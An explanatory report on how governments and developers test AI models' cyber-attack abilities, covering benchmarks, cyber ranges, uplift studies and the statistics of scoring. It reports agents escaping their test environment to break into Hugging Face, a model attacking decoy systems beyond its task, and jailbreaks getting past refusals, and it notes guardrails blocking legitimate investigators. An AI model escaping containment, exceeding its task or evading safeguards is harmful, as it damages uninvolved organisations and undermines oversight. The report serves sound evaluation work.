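# Government testing of AI models for cyber risk: who should do it, how it is measured and who pays

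## What is a cyber evaluation, and who are the evaluators?

A cyber evaluation is a structured test of how well an AI model performs the tasks involved in attacking or defending computer systems. The tester gives the model a piece of software or a practice network, sets a goal such as reading a hidden file, and records how far the model gets. AI developers run these tests before releasing their models. The British government has run them since 2023, and the US government runs them too. The results inform decisions about whether to release a model, who gets it first, and how quickly a bank or hospital needs to repair its software.

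### Basic terms

A vulnerability is a weakness in a computer system that somebody could use to do harm. *Vulnerability*, a glossary entry by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists more than a dozen definitions, nearly all variants of this one. Software companies can miss a vulnerability for years, just as a family can miss a broken latch on a back window. Security researchers call a flaw unknown to the software's developers a zero-day vulnerability.

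An exploit is a tool that "misuses a vulnerability to attack a system," as Brooklyn College's *Information Security* defines it. In the window example, it would be a bent wire that lifts the latch from outside. A patch is the repair. *Understanding Patches*, a guide from Louisiana State University, compares it to the cloth that covers a hole in clothing. The cloth does nothing until someone sews it on, and a published patch likewise doesn't protect a machine until its owner installs it.

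In *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI distinguishes vulnerability discovery (finding a security flaw) from exploit development (creating a way to use the flaw in an attack), and points out that an attacker needs both. A model may be good at only one of them.

An AI agent is a system that can take actions as well as answer questions. A chatbot can list the trains to Edinburgh, but an agent can also buy a ticket and rebook it if the railway cancels the train. In a notice asking for public comment, NIST (2026) described agents as capable of planning and of taking autonomous actions that affect real-world systems. In security work, an agent can run a program, watch it crash, change its approach and try again, for hours if necessary.

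An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers set during training, anyone can download. People can then run the model themselves or alter it, and the developer cannot take it back. A developer that keeps its weights private can still refuse a customer access. The difference matters for testing because if a government discovers a dangerous ability after the weights are out, nobody can recall them.

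A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring. CyberGym, for example, uses 1,507 past software vulnerabilities; the model reads a description of each and has to write code that makes the software crash. Benchmarks make it possible to compare models, but they don't show how a model would perform in real-world conditions.

### Four things a test may measure

Most published results concern capability, meaning what a model can do under test conditions. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that this model, built by the American company Anthropic, succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level hacking puzzles. That figure describes what the model could do when testers told it to attack and equipped it to do so.

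Uplift is how much better a person or group performs with the model than without it. Measuring it requires a comparison, ideally between similar people working on the same task with and without the model. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a serious flaw overnight and woke to a complete, working exploit. This suggests large uplift for novices but doesn't measure it, because nobody recorded how similar engineers did with ordinary tools or an older model.

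Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and account checks that a developer adds to stop misuse. An evaluator tests them by posing as a misuser and trying to get forbidden help. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, excludes this kind of testing from its guidance on benchmarks. It also excludes tests of agents because, it says, they raise extra questions of method, such as how to configure the sealed-off environment where the agent works.

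Another separate question is whether the model itself stays within its task when nobody has asked it to do harm. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* refers to reports that OpenAI models escaped their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A test of capability alone would measure the skill involved but not whether the models stayed within their task.

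These four quantities can move in different directions. A very capable model with strong safeguards may help a criminal less than a mediocre model with none. A model that refuses every request from strangers may still take unauthorized actions while working for its owner. An evaluator who publishes a single number for "cyber risk" should therefore say which quantity it measures.

### What measurement science adds

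NIST, part of the US Commerce Department, is the country's national measurement institute. NIST's *What Is a National Measurement Institute?* describes such a body as one that maintains a country's primary measurement standards and supplies expertise to people who write technical rules. Its field is metrology, which NIST's *Metrology* defines as the science of measurement and its application. The institute's oldest work concerns units such as the second and the kilogram, but the practices behind that work carry over to AI better than one might expect.

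A metrologist begins by defining the quantity to be measured. *A Careful Consideration of the Calibration Concept* (Phillips, Estler and colleagues, 2001) stresses both the definition of this quantity, called the measurand, and the conditions under which the result is valid. Even the width of a room needs a careful definition, because old walls lean and the width at the floor may differ from the width at the ceiling. "Hacking ability" is far less well defined. Keller, Steed and Bergman, in *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, write that many AI evaluations "do not precisely articulate what has been measured", let alone show that the measurement is valid. They call the underlying problem construct validity. For example, a benchmark measures how often a model answers mathematics questions correctly, but its readers conclude that the model can reason mathematically.

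The method also has to be repeatable, so that a different laboratory can get the same answer. For physical quantities, NIST relies on traceability, an unbroken chain of calibrations from a workshop's instrument back to a reference standard. For example, a NIST blog post on its vocabulary explains that the institute analyses a batch of cat food so thoroughly that manufacturers can measure the same material and check their own equipment against the result. Hacking ability has no obvious equivalent, because both the models and the software they attack change every few months. Evaluators can still write their procedures down. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced a draft guide in January 2026, divides the work into setting the objective and choosing the benchmark, running the test, and analysing and reporting the results. It acknowledges that consistent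 practices "are only beginning to emerge".

A metrologist reports a measurement with its uncertainty, for example that a wall is 8.0 metres wide, plus or minus 0.1. For AI tests, the size of the uncertainty depends on the question. NIST's *New Report*, on statistical models for AI evaluation, separates two questions that people often confuse: how well the model performs on the tasks in the benchmark (benchmark accuracy), and how well it performs across the wider population of similar tasks, of which the benchmark is only a sample (generalized accuracy).

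Suppose a model solves 60 of 100 hacking tasks, with one attempt at each. The simple way to calculate the standard error for generalized accuracy is to divide the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of tasks. The standard deviation is √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.49, so the standard error is 0.49 ÷ 10, or about 0.05. The 95% confidence interval is therefore roughly 50% to 70%. A rival that solves 65 of the tasks may be no better at hacking in general, even if repeated runs show that it is reliably better at these 100. Governments nearly always care about general ability, because real attackers' targets are not limited to those in a benchmark. But the interval covers only tasks similar to those in the test, and repeating the same tasks cannot show how well a score carries over to a defended company network.

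### The evaluators

Developers are the first to test their own models. They have the fullest access and can keep testing throughout training. Carlini and colleagues, for instance, describe how Anthropic regularly runs models against about a thousand open-source software projects and grades the worst crash each model can produce on a five-step scale. Developers also have a product to sell, which is the obvious reason to want someone else to check.

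CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is the US government's civilian testing centre and part of NIST. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (MacKenzie, *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*). It took its present name in 2026, after the federal government began replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026) reports that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate. According to NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre's mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities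 that may threaten national security, including cyber capabilities. The centre also examines foreign models, including GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

UK AISI is a British government body that has tracked the cyber abilities of AI models since 2023. It first tested chatbots by asking them questions, and later let models operate freely on a simulated network. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, the British agency that advises organisations on cyber defence.

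Intelligence and cyber agencies know things about real attacks that civilian testers do not. In the United States, the main ones are the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers signals intelligence and protects military and intelligence networks, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian federal systems. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), involves both agencies in designing a classified benchmarking process. The NSA's director decides which models meet the threshold to count as "covered frontier models".

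Outside evaluators are organisations that test models but neither develop them nor belong to a government. METR, a nonprofit, has published a protocol for evaluating AI agents that NAAIMES recommends. Irregular, a security company, built a test called CyScenarioBench, in which a model has to carry out an operation from start to finish. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have all published scores on it, and Epoch AI confirmed with Irregular that the scores are comparable between companies. An outside evaluator can therefore provide a common test for competitors who would be unlikely to accept one another's tests.

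### Why the question became urgent in 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that it would not put on general sale. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement, said that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had been in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, for 27 years and let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Anthropic instead offered the model to a group of companies and foundations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. They were to find and fix flaws in their software before comparable models spread. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the effort, which it called Project Glasswing, and $4 million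 in donations to open-source security groups.

*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) later confirmed that the jump in exploit development was what worried Anthropic most. Working from flaws in the Firefox browser, the company's previous best model had produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Carlini and colleagues add that nobody had trained the model specifically for this, and that the skill came from general improvements in coding and reasoning. If they are right, any developer that makes a model better at coding may also make it better at developing exploits, whether or not the developer is looking for that skill.

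On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Wall Street's banks to the Treasury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett confirmed the meeting on television, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). In May CAISSI announced that it would test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic from 2024, and UPI's *US government to test AI models, expand oversight* (2026) puts its total by then at more than 40 evaluations. Cybersecurity Dive called the plan a significant reversal for an administration that had scrapped earlier security reviews as too burdensome. The executive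 order of 2 June set up a voluntary framework and expressly ruled out reading its provisions as authority for compulsory licensing.

All this activity started from a company's description of its own product, much of which outsiders could not check. More than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, so Anthropic withheld the details and published cryptographic fingerprints of them, which will let anyone confirm later that the company held the evidence in April. In an early independent test by UK AISI, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the institute's simulated takeover of a corporate network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts, but the network had no active defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

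Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in exploit development, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. It was much less sure about the model's advance in finding vulnerabilities, because Project Glasswing had also brought a surge of spending on the search. In curl, a heavily audited library for transferring data, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI also attributed part of the public disagreement to a failure to define what was being measured. Some sceptics who thought Mythos Preview was no better than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 were relying on scores from an earlier internal version. The alarm therefore had a real basis, but the size of the advance depended on the skill measured and the version tested.

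Anthropic later changed the limited release. It launched a successor model, Claude Mythos 5, in June, and by October it was offering its most capable models to vetted security professionals through three tiers of access. Each new model needs testing that people outside the company can rely on.

A US government agency crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets national standards, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (ABC News, 2026). For AI, the roles are still in dispute. Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said in May that companies could not carry out national-security testing alone. Anthropic has suggested that an independent body, with members from business and government, might in time take over projects like Glasswing. In the Mythos case, the developer paid for the search for flaws, while a publicly funded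 British institute did some of the checking. Governments have yet to settle who should measure what these models can do and who should pay for it.

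## How is a model's hacking ability tested?

Evaluators turn a question, such as whether a model could break into a hospital's network, into a number. Most tests do this in much the same steps. ExploitBench, a benchmark released in May 2026, is a good example because its code is public and the British and American governments later used it to test a Chinese model.

### One evaluation from start to finish

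The evaluator first chooses which capability to test, often based on a threshold, a level of measured capability at which a developer has said it will act. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) collects the companies' thresholds, which require different kinds of test. OpenAI's highest threshold is for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, so an evaluator can test the model alone. Amazon's threshold is based on how much a model helps a moderately skilled person, so the test needs human participants.

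*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests exploit development. It measures how far a model can get towards taking control of heavily defended software when it already knows about a flaw. Earlier benchmarks mostly counted a crash as success, but Cheng and colleagues point out that a crash only shows that the flaw is real.

Lee and Brumley built ExploitBench's tasks from 41 real flaws, all since repaired, in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and several other browsers. Google offers $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for any of them, which gives some idea of the difficulty. The model receives a short description of the flaw and the patch that fixed it, so ExploitBench doesn't measure whether the model could have found the flaw itself. Evaluators who can't build their own tasks can use somebody else's, as several developers do with Irregular's CyScenarioBench.

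The model works on each ExploitBench task inside a container, a sealed package of software that behaves much like a separate computer. The model may take apart its own copy of V8, but the grading program runs the finished attack against an untouched copy. Lee and Brumley froze every component at a fixed date because an exploit that works today may fail after an update.

The test environment also has to contain the model. The OpenAI agents that escaped in the Hugging Face incident were taking a test called ExploitGym. *Cyber-Capable AI Agents* (Siddik, 2026) discusses that case alongside three that Anthropic disclosed, in which a supplier's practice environment had a live internet connection although the instructions described an offline simulation. Siddik wants evaluators to list every route out of the environment, test each one before the run, and decide in advance who will stop the test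 if something goes wrong. NIST has since issued key practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation.

ExploitBench gives every model the same six tools, including ones for running commands, reading files and submitting an attempt for grading. Each model gets 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley considered limiting spending or time instead, but decided that a spending limit would penalise models whose developers charge more, and a time limit would penalise models on slow servers.

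The researchers ran each model three times on each flaw and gave it credit for anything it achieved in any of the runs. This measures the most a model can do, which can be much more than it does on average. For example, a model that succeeds in half of its attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in three (1 − 0.5³). The whole study took 2,337 runs. Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the most expensive model, at about $204 a run, so its 123 runs in the main part of the study cost roughly $25,000.

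A program checks the results. For the harder steps, it hides a random number in memory that the model's code should not be able to reach, then tests whether the code can retrieve it. It does this three times with different numbers, so a memorised answer fails. A second program then searches the transcripts, the full records of what each model did, for refusals and signs of cheating such as tampering with the grader. Lee and Brumley also read a sample of the transcripts.

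Finally, the evaluator reports the results. ExploitBench divides exploit development into 16 steps, grouped in five tiers. In the lowest tier, the model gets the flawed lines of code to run, and in the second, it makes the program misbehave. In the third, it gains some control inside V8's sandbox, a walled-off area of memory meant to contain damage, and in the fourth, it gains control outside the sandbox. In the top tier, the model runs code of its own choosing, known as arbitrary code execution.

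All nine models reached the flawed code on at least 38 of the 41 flaws, but in the main part of the study only Mythos Preview reached the highest level, which it did on 18 flaws. Of the eight publicly available models, four rarely got further than making the program misbehave, and the other four nearly always got as far as the sandbox but did not escape it. A pass-or-fail score would have made those eight models look almost identical.

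The software around the model also affected the result. When Lee and Brumley added automatic reminders to keep going or to submit partial work, GPT-5.5 gained some control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13. With the same reminders, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because technical failures ended more of its runs early.

### Knowledge questions and puzzles

The cheapest test is a written exam. The evaluator asks how a certain kind of flaw arises or what a network tool does, and marks the answers against a key. A model can answer thousands of questions in a few hours. A very poor score is informative because a model needs this basic knowledge to carry out an attack. A good score is much less informative, since a model may be able to describe an attack that it couldn't carry out. UK AISI has moved on from asking questions to testing models as agents. OpenAI's *Path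 to Astra* (2026), an account of how the company tested its GPT-6 Astra model, describes benchmarks and expert-supervised attacks but no knowledge questions.

In a capture-the-flag puzzle, the model has to exploit a deliberate weakness in a small system to find a hidden string of text, the flag. Marking is easy because it only requires checking whether the model returned the right string. UK AISI sorts its puzzles into four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. On the two harder levels, it gives a model five runs at each puzzle and up to 50 million tokens (chunks of text, often parts of words) per run. No model could complete an expert puzzle before April 2025, a year before Mythos Preview reached its 73%.

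These puzzles are artificial. Each contains a planted weakness, so the model can safely assume that one exists, and the programs tend to be much smaller than commercial software. Once the best models solve nearly all the puzzles in a benchmark, their scores no longer show which model is better. Epoch AI blames this for some of the early confusion over whether Mythos Preview was better than GPT-5.5. The gap became clear only when harder tests appeared.

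### Exploit development

Two of those harder tests were ExploitBench, which examines one piece of software in fine detail, and ExploitGym, which covers a much wider range. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 tasks built from real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. For each task, the model gets an input that triggers the flaw and has two hours to turn it into a working exploit. To prove success, it must fetch a secret that it could read only by breaking in.

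A model can fetch the secret without using the assigned flaw, so a second AI model reads the transcript and decides whether the first one used it. Wang and colleagues checked two such judges against human experts on 58 runs. One agreed with the experts on all 58 and the other on 56. Mythos Preview fetched 226 secrets but used the assigned flaw for only 157 of them, while GPT-5.5 fetched 210 and used it for 120. The lower figures are better for comparing models on the same skill. But a security team would worry about the other successes too, since in many of them the model had found an easier way in.

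The 157 successes came with standard defences switched off. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with the defences on, most of the attacks failed, but the two best models still had some successes, with Mythos Preview completing 45 tasks and GPT-5.5 completing 21.

Other features of the test push the score down. When the researchers let Mythos Preview run for six hours, it was still producing new exploits after the first two. Some of the flaws may also be impossible to exploit, so the highest possible score is unknown, and 157 out of 898 shouldn't be read as 17% of the maximum.

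In a third test, SCONE-bench, Cheng and colleagues measured how much money models could steal from smart contracts, which are programs that hold and transfer funds on a blockchain. The test used copies of 12 contracts that thieves had robbed in 2026, after the models' training data ended. In simulation, Mythos Preview took $35 million, about $15 million more than the next-best model. A dollar figure is easier to understand than a count of tiers, although a few contracts with large balances can make up most of the total.

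Scores in this field go out of date within months. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* notes that the model had five attempts at each flaw, and that the result doesn't show whether it could break into any browser. OpenAI also suspected that some of these old flaws were in Astra's training data, so it built a new set from 20 serious V8 flaws that were made public more recently. Astra scored 39.0% on that set, more than three times the 11.5% scored by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. Astra's 39.0% is probably a better guide than its 100% to how it would handle a flaw it had never seen.

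### Cyber ranges and real systems

One exploit is rarely enough for a real intruder, who has to move from machine to machine, collecting passwords and working out which computer holds what they want. A cyber range tests whether a model can do this on a simulated network. In UK AISI's best-known range, The Last Ones, a complete attack takes 32 steps across about 20 machines and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Evaluators can measure how often a model finishes and also how many steps it completes on average, which lets them learn from failed attempts.

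Ranges test whether a model can follow a plan through a long task, which short puzzles can't test. But UK AISI describes its own ranges as small, undefended networks in which the attacker has already gained entry, so finishing one doesn't show that a model could get past an alert security team. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the average success rate on CyScenarioBench, which also tests whole operations, rose from 27% to 59% with that model.

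Another Irregular test, FrontierCyber, uses real software and hardware with no planted flaws. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol at the easy, medium and hard levels, but most medium and hard challenges remained unsolved, and neither model solved any at the top level. OpenAI's experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in both, and combined those in the browser into an attack that escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the host computer.

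Tests on real systems most closely resemble the attacks governments worry about, but they are hard to repeat. After a model finds a flaw, the tester reports it and the software's maintainers repair it, so the next model faces a different target. A model's failure is also hard to interpret, because the system may not have had a flaw that could be found.

### Studies of human uplift

None of these tests measures how much a model helps a person, which requires human volunteers. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes studies that treat the AI's help as an "intervention" and measure its effect, much as a medical trial measures the effect of a drug. Evaluators randomly choose which volunteers may use the model.

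Suppose 40 programmers take part, 20 in each group. Four succeed without the model and eleven succeed with it, so the success rate rises from 20% to 55%, an uplift of 35 percentage points. The standard error of that difference is √(0.2 × 0.8 ÷ 20 + 0.55 × 0.45 ÷ 20), or about 0.14, so the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 7 to 63 points. The model probably helps, but the interval is too wide to tell whether it helps a little or a lot. Narrowing it would take hundreds of volunteers, and the developer might well release a better model before they finished.

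This may be why controlled results for cyber uplift are scarce. OpenAI mentions no controlled trial of uplift in its account of Astra. Yet Google, Microsoft and Amazon all define their cyber thresholds partly by uplift, and a company with such a threshold that runs only automated benchmarks has to guess at the uplift. On 24 November NIST published a draft guide to uplift studies, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), and is taking comments until 22 February 2027.

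### Tests of safeguards

Evaluators usually switch off a model's safeguards to measure its hacking ability. When they test the safeguards themselves, they leave them on and either ask directly for forbidden help or use a jailbreak, a prompt designed to trick the model into complying.

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 on ExploitGym with OpenAI's standard filters on and without disguising their requests. The model made no progress on any task, and in 88.2% of cases the filters stopped it before it had used a tool. This is good evidence about casual misusers, but a determined one would disguise the request. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%.

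An attacker could still get past a 91.5% refusal rate by trying repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.915¹⁰, or about 59%. This isn't a forecast, because real attempts aren't independent and OpenAI also monitors accounts and runs separate filters. But a refusal rate is hard to interpret without knowing how many attempts an attacker gets.

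Safeguards can also block legitimate users. Siddik recounts that after the July incident, Hugging Face's staff tried to use commercial AI models to analyse the attack, but the models' guardrails blocked them because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. A test that counts only successful refusals would give the highest score to a model that refuses every request.

OpenAI now also tests whether a model keeps to its task. It added decoys to the hardest ExploitGym problems. These were security systems that the model could attack instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI warned in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

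### The Kimi K3 assessment

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. UK AISI and CAISI tested it together and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, when the weights were not yet public. They ran only some of their tests because they had a week and were limited by how the model was hosted. The two main tests were ExploitBench and The Last Ones.

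The assessment places Kimi K3 above GLM-5.2, until then the most cyber-capable open-weight model, and below the leading American models, whose weights are private. ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of a newspaper report, gives the American models' average on ExploitBench. The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2 never achieved arbitrary code execution.

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models (average) |
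|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model ran its own code | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 |
| Average step reached in The Last Ones (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Kimi K3 scored 32% but took over none of its targets, as the first two rows show. The score includes credit for the lower tiers, and all of Kimi K3's credit came from those.

On the simulated network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens. The best American models had completed it in six and seven of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems by itself if somebody directed it to and gave it initial access.

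Ten attempts are too few to measure a model's success rate precisely. By the standard exact method, one success in ten is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%, and a model that succeeds six times can't be distinguished from one that succeeds seven times. The broad ranking is more reliable, because the average step reached and the ExploitBench results both support it.

UK AISI and CAISSI also placed the models on a single scale of cyber capability, using an approach inspired by item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates question difficulty and candidate ability together. On their scale, 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 400 points higher has odds of ten to one, or about a 91% chance. For most models the estimate draws on many tasks of different kinds,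 but Kimi K3's is based only on the 41 tasks in ExploitBench, so the agencies give it a wider confidence interval. NIST has tried another statistical approach, generalized linear mixed models, on results from 22 language models and found that in many cases it quantifies uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

The agencies call the results preliminary and say they come from a small set of benchmarks. Their test network had no defenders and deliberately included a path for the attacker to follow. UK AISI planned to test Kimi K3 again once its weights were released, on the same basis as other open-weight models.

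The agencies tested the American models with safeguards disabled, but the versions on sale have them switched on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks. The table therefore compares the models' skill and doesn't show how much each would help a criminal.

### What NIST's draft guide asks for

NIST AI 800-2, the draft guide from January 2026, is the US government's main attempt to standardise automated benchmarks. The guide is voluntary and is mainly for technical staff who run evaluations, whether they work for a developer, a customer or an outside evaluator. Its first two practices ask evaluators to define a clear objective, then choose benchmarks that meet it. This order helps evaluators avoid running a popular benchmark and deciding afterwards what it measured. NAAIMES refers readers to the draft for problems specific to agents.

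The Kimi K3 assessment meets much of this. Its two main tests fit its question, and the agencies disclose the token limit, the number of attempts on the network and the state of the safeguards. Its reporting is weaker because the confidence intervals appear only as bars on charts, so readers have to estimate the numbers by eye.

NIST's draft concentrates on capability, and researchers at Princeton University argued in their comments that it should give reliability equal weight. In ExploitBench, Mythos Preview reached the top tier on 18 flaws, but typically in only two of three runs, and a best-of-three score hides the failed run. That unreliability matters to a company that wants a model to check its software every night, though it may not matter to an attacker who can keep trying. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) also asked NIST to consider readers without technical training,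 because insurers and regulators increasingly rely on these results.

NIST stopped taking comments on its January draft on 31 March 2026, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December. NAAIMES's own guide, published in July, still linked to the draft.

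## What can make a test score wrong?

A test score can be too low because the evaluator gave the model too little time, or too high because the model found the answer online. Chance can also raise or lower it. Some of these errors also occur in opinion polls and school exams, but others arose only when models began to work as agents. During several tests in 2026, models broke into the computers of organisations that had no connection to the tests.

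### Too little effort

A model's score depends on the tools, computing power and number of attempts it gets. Elicitation is the effort to get a model's best performance, and weak elicitation makes a model look less capable than it is. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) treats a success as a lower bound on what the model can do. A failure is harder to interpret because the model might have succeeded with a better prompt or a longer run.

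The number of attempts matters most when success is rare. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a server each time it tries, and the attempts are independent. Over twenty attempts, its chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. An evaluator who allows only one attempt will therefore probably see a failure, even though an attacker who can try twenty times without anyone noticing will probably get in.

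This calculation works for a single task but can give the wrong answer for an average over a whole benchmark. A model that scores 5% with one attempt per task may have a 5% chance of solving each task, in which case twenty attempts per task would raise its score to about 64%. Or it may always solve one task in twenty and never solve the rest, in which case its score would stay at 5%. Any other pattern would give a score between these two. The average alone can't predict the result, so the evaluator has to run the extra attempts.

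Testing a model with more computing power can also reveal behaviour that a smaller test misses. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face mainly to agents that used extremely large amounts of reasoning effort. A short test that used little computing power might have given no warning of it.

Most benchmarks also test one agent at a time. In the Hugging Face incident, about 1,200 agents shared what they had learned. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt judged in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. An attacker can also run many copies of a model, so a score for a single agent may be too low.

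Evaluators can deal with much of this by running the same test at several budgets and plotting the results. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, readers know it is a minimum. The report also needs to state the number of attempts, because a best-of-twenty score isn't comparable to a single-attempt score.

### Too few tasks

CAISI's benchmarks include Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from past hacking competitions. If a model solves half of them, the 95% confidence interval is 50% plus or minus about 15 percentage points. CAISI's published results for its internal version of CVE-Bench, which asks models to exploit publicly known flaws, covered only 15 tasks, so the margin for the same score would be about 25 points.

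Comparisons between models are even less certain. If two models each took a different set of 40 tasks, the margin of error on the difference between their scores would be about 22 percentage points. Giving both models the same tasks usually reduces that margin, because they tend to fail the same ones.

A model can fail every attempt at a test and still be capable of passing it. Suppose a model fails all ten of its attempts to take over a practice network. If its true success rate were 26%, it would still fail all ten about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05), so by the usual 95% confidence standard, ten failures can't rule out a success rate of up to about 26%. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 failures in a row.

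Running the same tasks again provides less information than running new ones. If an evaluator ran each of the 40 Cybench puzzles ten times and treated the 400 results as separate tasks, the calculated margin of error would be 5 points, which is too small. This is like asking 40 voters the same question ten times and claiming to have polled 400 people. If the model always solves the same 20 puzzles and never solves the other 20, the extra runs provide no new information about how it would do on new puzzles.

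Most models fall somewhere between that case and pure luck. With n tasks and k runs of each, the variance of the average score is B/n + W/(nk). Here B is the variance between tasks, which reflects how much they differ in difficulty for the model, and W is the variance between runs of the same task. More runs shrink only the second term. If B and W are both 0.125, running each of 40 tasks ten times instead of once reduces the margin from about 15 points to between 11 and 12. Even unlimited runs could not get it below about 11, so a narrower margin requires more tasks.

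NIST's statistical guidance, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), uses generalized linear mixed models to estimate how much of the variation in results comes from each of these two sources. In a simple version, the logarithm of the odds that an AI model solves a task equals the model's ability minus the task's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has an even chance of solving the task.

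The method also estimates the difficulty of each task, which can help evaluators find faulty ones. For example, if weak models pass a task that strong models fail, evaluators should check how it is graded. But benchmark builders tend to choose tasks that are public and easy to grade, and confidence intervals don't correct for that.

### Tests that models have outgrown

A test is saturated when the best models solve nearly all of it and it can no longer rank them. Even a model that solves all 40 tasks in a set might have a true success rate as low as 93% on similar tasks.

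A test can become too easy within months. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), it began running cyber evaluations in February 2025 with the 40 Cybench puzzles. By the release of Mythos 5 in June 2026, it had added harder benchmarks, including ExploitBench, which was then a month old. GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench by September. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months. A test that takes a year to build may be too easy by the time it is ready.

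A benchmark can also run out of useful tasks before any model scores 100%. OpenAI found 198 tasks, of the 898 in ExploitGym, that none of its models had ever answered correctly before the Hugging Face incident. If all 198 are impossible, the highest possible score is 78%, and Mythos Preview's 157 successes amount to 22% of the solvable tasks. Some of the 198 may be very difficult rather than impossible.

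Evaluators can delay saturation by giving credit for partial progress, as ExploitBench does, and by keeping harder tasks in reserve. They also need to remove impossible tasks, which in OpenAI's case did more than distort the score. Full marks on a saturated test still confirm that a model has reached a certain level.

### Answers seen in training

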